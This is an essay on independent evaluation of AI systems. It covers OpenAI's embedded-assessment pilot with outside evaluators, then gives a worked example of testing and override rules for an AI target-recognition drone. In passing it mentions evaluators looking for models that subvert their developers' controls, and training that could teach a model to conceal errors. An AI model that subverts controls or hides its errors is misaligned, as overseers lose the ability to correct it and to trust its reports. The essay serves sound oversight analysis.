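OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly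 for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares to contract work.

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. It may not redact a finding from Apollo's reports only because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

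Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

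OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

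Several of these terms are worth copying in a weapons contract, especially the right to disclose refusals and the complete report to a body above the managers concerned. But the arrangements can reveal very little about a weapon in use. Evaluators at OpenAI might discover that training has taught a model to conceal errors, but not whether a drone that uses the model mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher in dust, whether a tired operator notices, or what happens when the enemy jams the link. The military version may also have different tools, data and safeguards from the one they examined. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that testing a model alone can miss the effects of the software around it, according to EconoTimes.

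### Secrecy, scarce experts and war

Secrets can also leak from an outside evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators of a secret weapon should therefore hold clearances and work in government rooms on government computers. This shrinks the pool of evaluators, and members of a small cleared community may hope to work for one another later. Military evaluators therefore need to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods, both of which are included in OpenAI's protocols.

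Deep evaluation also takes a lot of skilled labour. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, on essentially one question at one company. GAO found that the test office's staff already have more work than they can handle. The services could save some of this labour by reusing each other's evidence. Courtney points out that if the Air Force certifies a model for aircraft engines, the Navy has no obligation even to read the evidence before testing the model for a ship's turbines. Relying on one central team is risky because its blind spots would affect every weapon, so a second team should repeat a sample of its tests.

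In wartime a commander may reasonably prefer an imperfect drone today to a proven one next year. But an emergency exception to testing may become permanent. The national missile defence system had its first operational flight test about 15 years after fielding. An emergency exception should therefore expire on a fixed date, and until then the evaluator should collect data from the units that have the weapon.

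### A worked example: the target-recognition drone

Suppose the Army wants those 2,000 drones to recognise enemy armoured vehicles and show them to an operator, who approves each attack. At $100 million, the program is too small for the operational testing law to cover it automatically. Congress would have to write the powers in the table into law; otherwise, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive them.

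| Decision | Who makes it | Who may override it, in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Test terms in the contract | Program manager, with the test office's consent | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Test plan and conditions | Director of the test office | Nobody |
| Suspension of armed use and further orders | Director of the test office | Deputy Secretary, for up to 90 days, with a copy to Congress |
| Whether an update needs a field trial | Director of the test office | Deputy Secretary, for up to 30 days, with a copy to Congress |
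| Removal of secrets from the public summary | Army security officer | Deputy Secretary |
| Stopping use of a drone that seems unsafe | Any commander who has it | A higher commander |

Under the contract, the program manager orders 100 drones and locks in the price of the other 1,900 until 60 days after the test report. The company agrees to list every AI component, allow inspection of the model on company premises, and install no update without the Army's permission. The drones must record why they marked each target. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's draft law would also require this. The program pays 1% of its budget into the evaluator's pool.

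For the test, intelligence agencies supply a list of enemy vehicles and ways of hiding them. A non-profit research centre collects secret images, including 3,000 of different civilian vehicles. The contractor's engineers first fly the drones with soldiers and repair what they can, and these flights do not count. Then the Army's test agency gives the drones to an ordinary infantry company, which uses them against an opposing force with jammers and nets. The director of the test office has chosen the conditions, and the office's staff watch.

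The contract allows the drone to mark no more than 0.1% of civilian vehicles as targets. It marks 9 of the 3,000, or 0.3%. A drone that just met the limit would mark 9 or more in only about one in 260 such tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The drone also finds 94% of enemy vehicles in the open but only 61% of those under nets.

The director reports both results to the Army, the Secretary and Congress, and suspends armed use and further orders. The public summary includes the verdict and the number of trials but omits the nets. A brigade already in combat asks for the drones anyway. The program manager cannot approve the request, but the Deputy Secretary can, and signs a 90-day release for that brigade, limited to areas without civilian traffic. The Deputy Secretary sends the reasons to Congress.

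For the first update, the company retrains the model on more civilian vehicles. The research centre runs the model on 6,000 new images of civilian vehicles, and the model marks one as a target. If the images are a fair sample, the true rate of this error is below 0.08% with 95% confidence. The director still requires a two-week field trial because the model has changed. The drone passes, the director lifts the suspension, and the program manager orders the other 1,900. Crews learn that the drone remains unreliable against nets.

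The second update changes only the operator's map. The program manager proposes to skip the field trial, and the director has five working days to disagree. The research centre confirms that the model's outputs have not changed. Three operators try the new map for a day to check that it does not hide a warning, and the director agrees to the release.

**The third update.** The enemy begins to cover its vehicles with a new pattern, and the drone misses most of them. The company retrains the model in six days. The new version finds the vehicles again, but it marks 14 of 6,000 civilian vehicles as targets, more than twice the limit. The director refuses to release it. The commander in the field appeals, and the Deputy Secretary overrides the director for 30 days. The override covers only units facing the new pattern, and again only away from civilian traffic. Everyone else keeps the previous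 version. The Army's test agency starts a field trial the same week, while the company works on the false alarms. If no version has passed when the 30 days end, the units must reinstall the previous version, unless the Deputy Secretary signs a new order and explains to Congress why the first order was not enough.
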